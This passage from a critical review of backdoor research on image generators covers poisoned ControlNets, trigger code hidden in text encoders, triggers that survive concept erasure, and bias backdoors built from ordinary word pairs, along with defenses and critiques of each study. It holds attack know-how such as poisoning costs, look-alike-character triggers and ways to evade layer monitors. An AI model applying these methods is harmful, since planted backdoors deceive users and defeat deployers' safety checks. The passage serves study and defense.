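An attacker doesn't have to put the trigger in the prompt. ControlNet is an add-on that lets a user guide the layout of an image with another picture. Software first reduces that picture to something simpler, such as its outlines. The ControlNet then adds its own contribution to the denoiser's estimate of the noise at every step:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)=\epsilon_b(z_t,t,c)+\epsilon_\phi(z_t,t,c)$$

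The term $\epsilon_b$ comes from the base model and $\epsilon_\phi$ from the ControlNet, and $c$ now includes the guiding picture. Training changes only the ControlNet, so the base model stays clean, as it does with a backdoored LoRA.

Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, put a backdoor in a ControlNet add-on. They placed a small logo on some of the training pictures and extracted the outlines again, so that the logo appeared in them as a pattern of lines. They paired these outlines with one fixed explicit image and trained with the usual loss. The ControlNet learned to push the generated image toward the explicit one whenever the outlines contained the pattern, whatever the prompt.

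The researchers used 1,000 training pictures and 100 test pictures from each of two collections, one of celebrity faces and one of objects. They counted a success if a classifier was more than 70% confident that the output was explicit and the output also resembled the planted image. The success rate varied with the share of poisoned training data:

| Base model and pictures | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
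|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, objects | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, objects | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, faces | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, faces | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Lapid and Dubin conclude that the attack succeeds over 90% of the time with as little as 1% poisoned data, but that holds for only two of the four combinations tested. More poisoned data didn't always make the attack more successful. On faces with Stable Diffusion v2, the success rate fell from 98% to 74% when the poisoned share rose from 1% to 5%. With 100 test pictures, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a big drop, so the result probably depends a good deal on the particular training run.

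It's also unclear who could carry out this attack. The researchers describe an attacker who contributes poisoned data but takes no part in training. Yet they stopped training early once the backdoor worked on all 50 validation pictures, which only someone who runs the training and knows about the backdoor could do. The results fit better with their other scenario, in which someone uploads a finished ControlNet. The researchers counted over 1,100 ControlNet versions on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site where almost anyone can upload one.

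According to the paper, the backdoored ControlNets are indistinguishable from clean ones when the mark is absent. This claim needs more support, because the paper measures quality for ControlNets whose training data was 1%, 5% or 10% poisoned, but not for one trained only on clean data. The paper tests no defenses, and recommends checking where training data comes from and developing detectors for this kind of add-on.

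They counted an image as a success only if an automatic classifier labeled it explicit, so a deployer who ran that classifier with the same threshold would have blocked all of those images. Hateful memes are harder to stop this way.

The mark also has to be in the guiding picture. A user who draws their own sketch is unlikely to include it by accident, but someone who downloads a template from the attacker could include it without knowing. A faint mark might be enough, since on objects the backdoor reached nearly full strength while the mark was still quite faint. The backdoor almost never worked when the user set the ControlNet's influence low, so a deployer who tests only at a low setting could miss it.

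### A backdoor in the model's own code

A backdoor in the model's own code is harder to spot than a script that rewrites prompts. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to the file that defines how a text encoder computes its embedding, without retraining the model or poisoning any data.

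The extra lines check the prompt for a trigger and, if they find it, add a fixed list of numbers to the encoder's intermediate result:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x)=\phi(x)+T(x)\,s$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the normal embedding of prompt $x$, and $T(x)$ is about 1 if the trigger is present and about 0 if it isn't. The steering vector $s$ represents the unwanted content. The researchers calculated it by averaging the encoder's outputs for prompts with that content and for prompts without it, then taking the difference. Adding $s$ pushes the embedding toward nudity or violence but keeps much of the original scene. Without the trigger, the model works as it did before, so tests of ordinary image quality can't reveal the backdoor.

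As the trigger, the team used a character that looks identical to a normal letter. They tested three generators on about 10,500 everyday photo captions, and on 463 harmless rewrites of prompts from a benchmark of attacks on image generators. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, judged whether each image contained nudity or violence. With the trigger present, it answered yes this often:

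| Model | Nudity, everyday captions | Nudity, rewritten prompts | Violence, everyday captions | Violence, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 68.0% | 27.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 71.9% | 52.4% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 90.5% | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.6% |

On everyday captions without the trigger, all three models produced each kind of content less than 1% of the time, so the base rate explains almost none of the unsafe images that appeared with the trigger. The wording of the rest of the prompt mattered a lot for the older model. A Stable Diffusion 2.1 user whose everyday caption contained the trigger would get nudity about one time in five, and might assume that the model had made a mistake.

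Briglia and colleagues suggest that the larger text encoders in the newer models may amplify the attack. That's possible, but they also tuned the strength of the steering vector for each model. They used a much stronger vector for FLUX.1, where weaker ones had little effect, and a moderate one for both versions of Stable Diffusion because stronger steering damaged the pictures. The table therefore doesn't show that newer models are more vulnerable in general.

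The researchers tested whether people could find the extra code by giving 14 machine learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of two model files. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most people preferred the backdoored versions, by 8 to 6 for one model and 10 to 4 for the other. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

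The study was small, the reviewers had little time, and the files came from models that interpret or search for images, not from generators. But the reviewers were given the right files, whereas a deployer would have to find the suspicious one among many. A simple precaution would probably work better than careful reading. If a model is supposed to use a standard text encoder, the deployer can automatically compare its code with the official version, or load the weights into the official code, which leaves out any lines the attacker added. Neither method works for a model with a new design, because it has no official version.

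The team also built a monitor that looks for unusual jumps between layers as a model processes an input. On an image-search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On a model that answers questions about images, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. The researchers didn't test the monitor on image generation. They point out that an attacker could avoid a sudden jump by spreading the push over several layers.

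False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, a monitor with the image-search model's error rate would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The monitor would be more useful for investigating a suspicious prompt, because the researchers could also identify the word containing the trigger, which they did correctly in 94% of the image-search cases.

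### What a deployer can miss

Suppose a share $f$ of prompts sets off a backdoor, and a deployer tests the model on $n$ prompts of the same kind. The chance that the deployer never sees the payload is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If one prompt in 10,000 activates the backdoor, a deployer who tests 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of missing it. A service that handles 100,000 prompts a day would then show the payload to about ten people every day, and they would notice it at once.

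Testers don't use the same mix of prompts as ordinary users, and an attacker can take advantage of this. A backdoor tied to cats is a poor choice because testers often ask for cats. A secret character almost never comes up in testing, but it rarely comes up in ordinary use either. The targeted-community scenario is more worrying than both because people in the community regularly use a prompt that outside testers may never think of.

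Deployers need safeguards that don't require knowing the trigger. An output checker is a reasonable defense against nudity but a much weaker one against hate symbols. Concept erasure can remove some unsafe content from a model, though certain backdoors can bring it back. Trigger search tries to work out an unknown trigger from the model itself.

User complaints also help. A deployer might dismiss the first report as a jailbreak or a random failure, so it's worth running the same prompt on a clean copy of the model. This test requires the prompt exactly as the user entered it, along with any guiding picture. If a support worker retypes the prompt from a screenshot, a look-alike letter used as the trigger becomes an ordinary one and the backdoor doesn't activate. Wu and colleagues suggest that once the deployer has confirmed the problem, they fine-tune the model on the reported prompt with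 suitable pictures. That would fix that prompt, but replacing the model would be safer, because whoever planted one backdoor may have planted others.

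## Hidden triggers that bring back content removed for safety

A user who types a secret trigger to get an explicit picture won't report it, so the deployer has to rely on the model's safeguards. An attacker with access to the model before the deployer makes it safe can try to plant a trigger that still works afterward.

### Four places for a safeguard

Developers and deployers can put a safeguard at four points between the training data and the finished image:

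| Safeguard | What it inspects | What a hidden trigger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Pictures and captions before training | A harmless caption can accompany an unsafe picture, and later tampering with the weights avoids the filter altogether |
| Concept erasure | The model's response to a concept's name and related wording | The trigger reaches the concept by a route the edit may not cover |
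| Prompt filter | The user's text | The text contains nothing suspicious |
| Output checker | The finished image | Nothing, because the image shows the same content whatever the prompt was |

Data filtering helps only partly. *Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had filtered its training data, with v1.4. On a set of sexual prompts, v2.1 produced 65.4% fewer images with nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that training collections are so large that exhaustive filtering remains difficult. A filter that inspects images can catch an explicit one even if its caption is innocent, but it has nothing explicit to detect when the attacker wants to preserve a celebrity's face.

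Most concept-erasure methods retrain part of a finished model or rewrite its cross-attention matrices with a formula. Others steer each image away from the concept during generation, which adds computation to every request, according to *TEA* (2026). Erasure appeals to people who release models for download because the edit is in the weights, whereas users can delete a prompt filter or an output checker from the code.

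Prompt filters are the easiest safeguard for a trigger to defeat. If the model treats a meaningless string as another name for nudity, a prompt can request nudity without containing a banned word. The deployer could block strange strings, but an attacker can use an invented person's name instead. In one experiment, such a name worked about as well as a random string.

An output checker doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitor that checks the user's text and pictures, then checks the final image before the user sees it. The checker still has to recognize the content, which is harder for hateful memes than for nudity. To enforce the removal of a particular person, it would also have to recognize that person's face.

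### How often erased content returns

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, call this attack an erasure-evasion backdoor. The attacker trains the model to respond to a harmless-looking trigger as it would to the name of a concept that someone is likely to erase. A well-meaning third party then erases the concept, finds that its name no longer produces it, and offers the model to users as safe.

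The researchers tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. UCE, ESD and MACE are standard methods, while RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn also search for other inputs that might bring the concept back. The researchers used these methods to erase ten celebrities, everyday objects such as birds and ships, and explicit content.

The most persistent backdoor, which spread its changes across the whole denoiser, brought back a celebrity in up to 82.5% of images and an object in up to 94.4%. It increased explicit content up to 16 times. Each of these figures is the worst result among six erasure methods, so the full results give a fairer picture:

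| Erasure method | Images showing the erased celebrity | Images showing the erased object | Exposed body parts, without and with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.5% | 94.2% | 83 → 897 |
| ESD | 55.0% | 70.8% | 197 → 820 |
| MACE | 49.2% | 73.5% | 45 → 315 |
| RECE | 79.7% | 94.4% | 52 → 819 |
| Receler | 19.0% | 34.9% | 34 → 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 57.1% | 61.6% | 18 → 38 |
| Average | 57.1% | 71.6% | 72 → 503 |

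The counts came from classifiers. The base rate was zero for celebrities and about 10% for objects, because a ten-category classifier is right a tenth of the time by chance.

No method did well on all three kinds of content: celebrities, objects and explicit content. Receler resisted the trigger best on celebrities and objects, but even without a backdoor, it reduced how often the model drew other celebrities recognizably from 91.6% to 67.4%. AdvUnlearn did not cause this decline and resisted the trigger best on explicit content, but the trigger still brought back the removed celebrity in more than half of the images.

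The 16-fold increase comes from RECE, where the number of exposed body parts rose from 52 to 819. UCE's count rose from 83 to 897, which is a higher final count but a smaller relative increase. One picture can contain several exposed body parts, so these aren't counts of unsafe images.

The tests also used different kinds of prompts. For celebrities and objects, the trigger replaced the name, so the prompt did not indicate the content. For explicit content, the researchers added the trigger to 931 prompts classed as sexual in a benchmark. The explicit-content test shows that the trigger can undo erasure, but not that it would produce nudity from a non-sexual prompt.

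Braun and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't modify the model directly and only publishes mislabeled pictures for others to train on. This attack was strongest after erasure with RECE, reaching 80.2% for celebrities, 92.7% for objects and about six times more explicit content. Across all six erasure methods, it averaged about 37% for celebrities, 59% for objects and 2.2 times more explicit content. AdvUnlearn removed the celebrity backdoor almost completely, leaving 0.3%. With ESD and AdvUnlearn, the poisoned models produced less explicit content than the clean ones.

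The data-only attack is also less realistic than it sounds, because one percent of the training pairs carried the backdoor, which would mean ten million pairs in a collection of a billion. The researchers expect a smaller share to work with longer training but didn't demonstrate this. The attack also had a visible side effect, as the share of other celebrities that the classifier recognized fell from 91.6% to 77.0% before any erasure.

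The stronger attack also worked on other models. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, the researchers could get only three of the erasure methods to work, and the trigger brought back the celebrity in 71.3% to 91.2% of images. On FLUX.1, which has a newer design, they tested explicit content with two erasure methods. The attack raised the count of exposed body parts from 275 to 761 with ESD and from 245 to 702 with UCE. The lower counts are already high, so either method leaves too much explicit content on FLUX.1 even without a backdoor.

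### Why erasure misses the link

ESD shows the difficulty most clearly because its training target is a short formula:

$$y=\epsilon^*(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\mu\left[\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon^*(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is the noise estimate from a frozen copy of the model before erasure, $c_e$ is the embedding of the concept's name and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The difference in brackets is the change that the name makes to the noise estimate. ESD trains the model to output $y$ when given the name, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction, and $\mu$ sets the size of the shift. The formula doesn't include the trigger, so training changes the model's response to it only by accident, through weights that the name and the trigger share. This still lowered the trigger's success rate for celebrities from 91.8% before erasure to 55.0% after ESD.

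A backdoor of this kind also needs the model to retain some ability to draw the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between models that avoid a concept when given its name and models that have really become unlikely to draw it. They erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4. After erasure with UCE, the name produced the erased concept only 4.4% of the time. When the researchers searched for an input embedding that would bring the concept back, without changing the weights, the rate rose to 71.2%.

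Removing a concept more thoroughly also harms the model's ability to generate other concepts. One method directly trained the model to make the concept unlikely, and the same search then succeeded only 0.6% of the time. However, a classifier recognized unrelated concepts in 52.2% of that model's images, compared with 75.0% after UCE. A deployer who wants people to use the model therefore has good reason to choose the weaker erasure.

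Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked inside the models instead of searching for inputs. They found a few dozen internal features that responded less to the concept after erasure, then strengthened those features while the erased model generated images. In models erased with UCE, this brought back cats in 76% of images, bicycles in 100% and nudity in 59%, while strengthening random features brought them back in at most 5%. Monet's style never returned. The strengthening signal came from the original model, so it may have supplied some of the missing information as well as revealing what remained. Even so, a concept's absence from ordinary test images is poor evidence that the model has lost it.

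The more robust erasure methods also search for other inputs that produce the concept. RECE finds an embedding that makes the edited cross-attention layers produce the values that the concept's name used to produce, erases that embedding too, and repeats the search. This works when the backdoor is in those layers. When Braun and colleagues put the link between trigger and celebrity there, the trigger still brought back the celebrity in 68.9% of images after UCE, but in none after RECE, which adds the search to UCE's method. When they spread the link across the denoiser, RECE's search mostly missed it, and the trigger brought back the celebrity in 79.7% of images.

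Results for backdoors in the text encoder fit the same explanation. Such a backdoor maps the trigger to an embedding close to the concept's own. An eraser that edits the denoiser therefore affects the trigger much as it affects the concept's name, and most of these erasers nearly eliminated the celebrity backdoor. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder instead, and the trigger still worked afterward in 44.1% of celebrity images and 82.8% of object images.

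### What a defender can do

The simplest precaution is to start from an official copy of the model rather than a third party's version. The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the deployer erases the concept, so this protects against anyone who tampers with a public model and uploads the result. It doesn't help if the original developer trained on poisoned data.

It also helps to continue the erasure past the natural stopping point, when the concept's name no longer works. In tests on three celebrities, the trigger still worked about half the time when Receler reached that point. Further erasure suppressed the trigger more, but the model's accuracy on other celebrities fell below 80%.

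Sometimes a backdoor can be noticed because it makes the celebrity's name harder to erase. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, RECE reduced recognition of the celebrity to 0.4% in a clean model but only to 34.0% in a backdoored one. A deployer who sees erasure fall short like this should suspect the model before the erasure method. The sign is unreliable, though, since on v1.4 AdvUnlearn reduced recognition to 0.1% while the trigger still worked in most images.

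A deployer with a clean reference model can statistically compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Braun and colleagues tried this with WeightWatcher. The backdoor in the cross-attention layers stood out clearly, but the ones in the text encoder and across the denoiser were harder to spot. Monitoring the model's internal activity for unusual prompts worked better against the most persistent backdoor.

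An attacker can plant several triggers, so a defender who finds one may still miss others. When the researchers gave a single celebrity three triggers, all three survived every erasure method to some degree. Planting five backdoors for five different celebrities was less reliable, and two of the backdoors barely worked even before erasure.

Braun and colleagues also suggest using the attack as a test. A defender plants a known backdoor in a private copy of the model, applies an erasure method and checks whether the trigger survives. This shows whether the method removes hidden links or only blocks the obvious wording, but it can't reveal a trigger that someone else planted. The defender should run each test prompt with several different starting noises, since *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe with one starting noise can produce the erased concept with another.

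For a hosted service, an output checker is probably the best protection against explicit content. The researchers counted explicit images with a detector called NudeNet, so, as with the backdoored ControlNets, a deployer could have caught every image they counted by running NudeNet at the same threshold. The backdoor also matters most on hosted services, because someone with a suitable computer can download a version of Stable Diffusion with nothing erased and doesn't need a secret trigger.

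### Backdoors that block unsafe images

Defenders can use the same technique in reverse, so that an unsafe prompt is the trigger and a harmless picture is the payload. Zhao and colleagues built Buster on the Rickrolling method, which changes only the text encoder. They trained the encoder to turn unsafe prompts into the embedding of "a photo of a cute cat" by minimizing

$$L=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{v\in B}d\big(T(v),\tilde T(v)\big)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{w\in B'}d\big(T(s),\tilde T(w)\big)$$

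$T$ is the original encoder, $\tilde T$ is the new one, and $d$ measures the distance between two embeddings. The first sum keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts $v$ unchanged. The second sum moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts $w$ toward that of the cat prompt $s$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second sum.

The trigger has to be the meaning of the prompt, because a list of words would block too many harmless requests. For example, a request for a gym poster that forbids nudity mentions nudity but should still produce a poster. The researchers therefore trained the encoder on pairs of similar prompts with opposite intentions. With the trained encoder, a prompt for three naked people running produced three cats running down a road.

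On sexual prompts, Buster removed 92.1% of the images that NudeNet flagged in the unprotected model. ESD removed only slightly fewer, 88.6%, and Buster had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection as the test. On a separate collection with 33 prompts per category, the removal rate ranged from 78.8% for illegal activity to 97.0% for harassment. The paper also reports 100% removal on prompts from the forum 4chan, but nearly all the scores on that set are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests the unprotected model produced only about seven unsafe images.

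Buster degraded ordinary images only slightly, raising FID from 17.0 to 17.9 and lowering the CLIP score from 24.7 to 24.1. It also removed between 92.5% and 95.6% of unsafe images across four kinds of jailbreak. On SDXL, the researchers changed only one of the two text encoders and still removed 88.7% of the images with nudity.

Buster is vulnerable because all its protection is in one replaceable file. A user with the files can swap the modified encoder for the standard CLIP one, as Zhao and colleagues did to create their unprotected baseline. This requires no retraining, which they assume users can't do, though they accept that users may switch off external filters. Buster is therefore better suited to a service that keeps its model on its own servers than to a model released for download.

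*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the protection in an add-on instead. Textual inversion teaches a generator a new subject, such as a particular building, by creating an embedding for a made-up word. Embedding files are only kilobytes in size, and people share or sell them online. Someone who publishes an embedding may be willing to let others draw the building in any style, but not to let them fake a picture of it burning.

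To prevent this, the publisher trains the embedding to work normally in most prompts but produce an unrelated picture, such as a red teapot, when the prompt also contains a censored word. The restriction still applies if users get an unmodified generator from elsewhere, which isn't true of Buster or concept erasure. It isn't a malicious payload as long as the publisher tells users about it.

The researchers tested four cases on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including a landmark on fire and sexual images of a person. Human inspectors counted the images that failed to show what the censored prompt asked for. These made up 2% to 23% of images with ordinary embeddings and 99% to 100% with the protected ones. The word "fire" alone set off a backdoor trained on "on fire". Adding random noise to the protected embedding lowered the protection rate only to about 93%.

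An embedding holds very little information, though, so it has room for only a few censored words. With three words and three replacement pictures, some of the pictures blended, and an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot. The publisher also has to list the words in advance and train the embedding from scratch, so a sharing platform can't simply add the protection to files people have already uploaded. A later version of the work, *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the protection also covers synonyms and combinations of censored words.

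Both versions protect a particular file, not the subject. The researchers assumed in their 2023 experiments that a malicious user can't create their own embedding, yet needed only five pictures of each subject to make theirs. Anyone who can run the training program could find five photos of a famous building or a public figure and make an unrestricted embedding.

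## Demographic and political bias tied to ordinary words

To reach ordinary users, an attacker needs a trigger that users will type on their own and a payload that they won't complain about. Naseh and colleagues tried to achieve both by using two common words together as the trigger, such as "doctor" and "reading", and changing only details the prompt doesn't specify. They first described the attack in June 2024 in *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors*, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025 as *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*. The detailed results below come from the October 2024 version; the 2025 abstract makes more modest claims in a few places.

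### How two words become a trigger

The attacker picks a noun, a verb or adjective to go with it, and a visible trait. GPT-4 writes short scene descriptions that include all three, and Midjourney turns them into pictures. The attacker then deletes the trait from each caption, so the caption for a picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading mentions only a doctor reading.

The caption is accurate but incomplete. The denoiser lowers its loss by predicting what is in the picture, so it learns to add dark skin when it receives those words. If trained only on poisoned pairs, it would also learn to do this when "doctor" appears without the other word. To prevent that, the researchers trained on 400 poisoned pairs, 400 ordinary pairs with only the first word, and 400 with only the second.

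True captions also help the attacker get past data filters. Some earlier attacks labeled pictures of cats as dogs, and software that compares pictures with captions could discard many such pairs. Naseh and colleagues kept only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3, the same cutoff as in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million picture-caption pairs from the web. About 78% of their pairs passed. They describe checking the pairs after deleting the trait from the caption, but in their pseudocode the check comes first. The order matters because a company's filter would check only the final caption.

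*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a later attack that also keeps captions consistent with their pictures. The attack adds nearly invisible noise to the pictures and uses a combination of synonyms and sentence structure as the trigger.

Attackers have to make their own pictures because the web has so few suitable ones. In LAION-400M, 1,005 captions contain both "president" and "writing", but only one of the matching pictures shows a bald president in a red tie. Only seven captions contain both "professor" and "cinematic", and none of their pictures shows a woman.

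A weakness of the attack is that the two trigger words, though each is ordinary, may rarely appear together. The researchers searched large collections of real Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts and found too few with both words to use, so they had GPT-4 write all the test prompts for the full trigger. Most users might go a long time without setting off one of these backdoors. An attacker could choose a more common pair, but testers would then be more likely to type it too.

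### How much the images change

For each backdoor, the researchers wrote 300 varied prompts with both words and generated 20 images per prompt, from the backdoored model and from the clean one. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, checked each image for the trait. The bias rate is the share of images that have it:

| Trigger words | Payload | Clean model | Backdoored model | Ratio |
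|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 |
| Chinese, eating | Old | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 |
| professor, cinematic | Female | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 |

The first three backdoors are in SDXL and the others in Stable Diffusion v2.

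The 2024 abstract gives the increase as four to eight times, but only four of the six backdoors fall in that range. The age backdoor raised the rate 1.6 times, and no attack could have raised it more than 2.3 times, because the clean model already drew an old person in 43.9% of images. The 2025 abstract omits the range. Ratios are a poor summary of these results because they depend heavily on the base rate. The backdoor for dark-skinned doctors added the most percentage points, 62.6, but three others have a higher ratio.

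The professor backdoor shows why an auditor needs a clean copy of the model. The clean model drew a woman in 8.6% of images and the backdoored model in 68.5%, which is closer to equal numbers of men and women. An auditor who used equal numbers as the standard would therefore be more suspicious of the clean model.

The researchers also ran a simpler test, generating 1,000 images from a single short prompt for each backdoor. The rates were much higher: 88.6% for the bald president, 99.4% for the female professor, 74.3% for Einstein's top hat, and 100% for both the old Chinese person and the dark-skinned doctor.

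Several things probably explain this. "A photo of a doctor reading a book" contains little besides the trigger words, so little competes with them. It is also closer in length to the training captions, which had at most 20 tokens, whereas a third of the varied prompts had more than 30. And a long prompt may specify clothes or a setting, which leaves less room for the payload.

The results on varied prompts are the better guide to what users would see. They also include clean rates. The single-prompt results don't, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 100% for old Chinese people is due to the backdoor. Even the results on varied prompts may overstate the attack's success, because GPT-4 wrote both those prompts and the training captions, and real users write differently.

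### When only one of the words appears

If the trigger worked perfectly, a prompt with only one of the two words would get the same images as before. In practice the payload leaks:

| Payload | First word alone, clean → backdoored | Second word alone, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, with a red tie | president: 8.5% → 18.6% | writing: 0.3% → 1.0% |
| Old | Chinese: 32.1% → 42.6% | eating: 23.1% → 29.8% |
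| Female | professor: 14.7% → 59.7% | cinematic: 15.8% → 37.9% |
| Yellow wall | president: 19.4% → 20.4% | writing: 20.4% → 22.9% |
| Dark skin | doctor: 16.6% → 33.9% | reading: 9.8% → 31.1% |
| Top hat | Einstein: 7.8% → 13.4% | writing: 5.4% → 6.4% |

When neither word appeared, no rate changed by more than two percentage points.

The leak is worst for professors. The word "professor" alone produced a woman in 59.7% of images, and adding "cinematic" raised that only to 68.5%. If people asked for a professor 20 times as often as for a cinematic professor, about 94% of the extra women would come from prompts without "cinematic".

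Naseh and colleagues treat the leak as a limitation, but not a critical one in most cases. However, it undercuts one of their main claims, that a defender has to find the right combination of words. An auditor who compared the two models on ordinary prompts about professors or doctors would see a clear difference without knowing the second word. The bald president and the top hat are harder to find this way, because "president" alone raised the rate of baldness by only about 10 points and "Einstein" alone raised the rate of top hats by only about 6.

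The attacker can reduce the leak by adding more ordinary pairs that contain only one of the trigger words. Adding more poisoned pairs makes the payload appear more often but also worsens the leak. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with their meaning-based backdoor and added a training term meant to stop incomplete triggers from activating it.

### Cost, dilution and retraining

The poisoned pairs cost $13 to $18, most of it for Midjourney. Each attempt costs two to three cents and about 80% are good enough, so 400 usable pictures cost $10 to $15. GPT-4 adds $2.80. Reusing prompts lowers the total to between $5.30 and $6.30. The 2025 abstract puts the cost of the attack at $10 to $15. The attack is clearly cheap, although none of these estimates includes the 800 ordinary pairs or the computing time for fine-tuning.

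An attacker who can't control the whole training set needs the poisoned pairs to work when mixed with other data. The researchers tested this only for the dark-skinned doctor and the top hat, by mixing the same examples into fine-tuning sets of 10,000 to 200,000 pairs. Both traits still appeared well above their base rates in the largest set, where the poisoned pairs made up 0.2% of the data.

This is a realistic threat to a company that fine-tunes a model on data from an untrusted supplier. It is less practical for an attacker who plants pictures on the web, because 0.2% of a collection the size of LAION-400M would be 800,000 poisoned pairs, which would cost roughly $26,000 to $36,000 at the same prices. The attacker would also have to get the ordinary one-word pairs into the collection or accept a bigger leak. A much smaller share might be enough, since the two words rarely occur together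 in other captions, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened both backdoors but did not remove them. After fine-tuning on 50,000 clean pairs, the most the researchers tried, the traits were still more common than in the clean model. Deployers who adapt a downloaded model often use far fewer pairs.

### How far to trust the labels

All of these rates depend on LLaVA's answers, which the researchers compared with human labels on 500 images from each of the dark-skin and top-hat backdoors. The human labels recorded dark skin in 89.0% of images and LLaVA's in 87.4%, and the two matched on 97.6% of individual images. Both recorded a top hat in 73.4% of images, but they differed on nearly one image in ten, with equal numbers of errors in each direction.

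That is good agreement for two traits that are fairly easy to see. It is weaker evidence about whether somebody "looks old", which is more a matter of opinion. That trait also had the smallest measured effect.

In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that the attack works. They used the same method to plant 17 different traits in Stable Diffusion v2, including dark skin, baldness and a fedora. They scored the results with three models that interpret images, and every trait except red glasses scored above 80% with all three.

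These rates lack a clean-model baseline, though, which matters for some of the traits. The supplement to the conference version, *AutoDebias* (2026), lists a backdoor that makes a working nurse female. A clean model probably draws most nurses as women already, so a rate between 85% and 91% is hardly evidence of a backdoor.

The three judges' results also differed widely at times. After Cai and colleagues tried to remove the dark-skin backdoor with UCE, the concept-erasure method, Qwen-2.5-VL still detected the trait in 95.0% of images and LLaMA-3.2 in 96.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash detected it in only 1.7%. For the gender backdoor, the same three reported 55.0%, 0% and 95.0%. The judges may have interpreted the questions differently, or some of the reported figures may be wrong. Either way, nobody should rely on a single automatic judge for a demographic trait without having people check a sample.

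Cai and colleagues also built a detector. It shows Gemini a few images from a prompt that contains the trigger and asks which unrequested traits keep recurring. The detector reports a trait only if it appears in at least three images and

$$\frac{\text{images with the trait}}{\text{all images}}-P_{\text{expected}}>0.6$$

where $P_{\text{expected}}$ is how often the trait should appear. With ten images, the detector was right 91.6% of the time on average, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias, an older tool for finding unplanned bias.

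The gap is less clear than that comparison suggests. The figure for OpenBias averages only two of the five trait categories, because it had no result for the other three. People had also removed images in which the planted trait was missing or unclear, which makes detection easier. With the clean model's rate as $P_{\text{expected}}$, only one of the six backdoors in the first table above, the dark-skinned doctor, would exceed the 0.6 threshold on varied prompts. The detector also needs images from a triggered prompt, so it is useful only to someone who already suspects that prompt.

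Once the detector had identified a trait, the team retrained the model to avoid it. This lowered the average rate from about 90% to between 12% and 20%, depending on the judge.

### The argument that users will not notice

Naseh and colleagues argue that their attack is stealthy for roughly this reason:

1. Users check whether an image matches their prompt.
2. The payload changes only what the prompt left open.
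3. So users will not notice the payload.

The second premise has decent support. On prompts with both trigger words, the backdoored and clean models had CLIP scores of around 20, which differed by at most 0.1 for all six backdoors, so the backdoored models' images matched their prompts about as well as the clean model's did.

The first premise is an assumption, because the researchers didn't show the images to users and ask what they noticed. The people who labeled images were looking for a particular trait, so their accuracy doesn't measure how well people who aren't looking for it would notice it.

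Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who asks for Einstein writing a letter and gets Einstein in a top hat has an image that matches the prompt, but the hat is odd enough to notice. People have to look at an image to check it against a prompt, and they can notice things they weren't checking for.

The researchers consider their rates on varied prompts low enough to go unnoticed, but they have no evidence about the rate at which users would start to notice. A user who repeats a short prompt would also see rates closer to the higher single-prompt ones.

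Researchers disagree about how subtle these payloads are. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes explicit traits such as black skin and a shaved head as "easily detectable" when specific inputs trigger them. The paper proposes a rival attack with a less obvious payload, so its authors had a reason to understate how subtle the older one is. Experiments on how well people notice bias would be better evidence than either claim.

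The team's wording has become more careful. In 2024 they concluded that the biases "remain largely undetectable". The 2025 abstract says only that biased images are difficult to detect "without knowing that bias in advance", which is much easier to defend.

### Is a bald president political?

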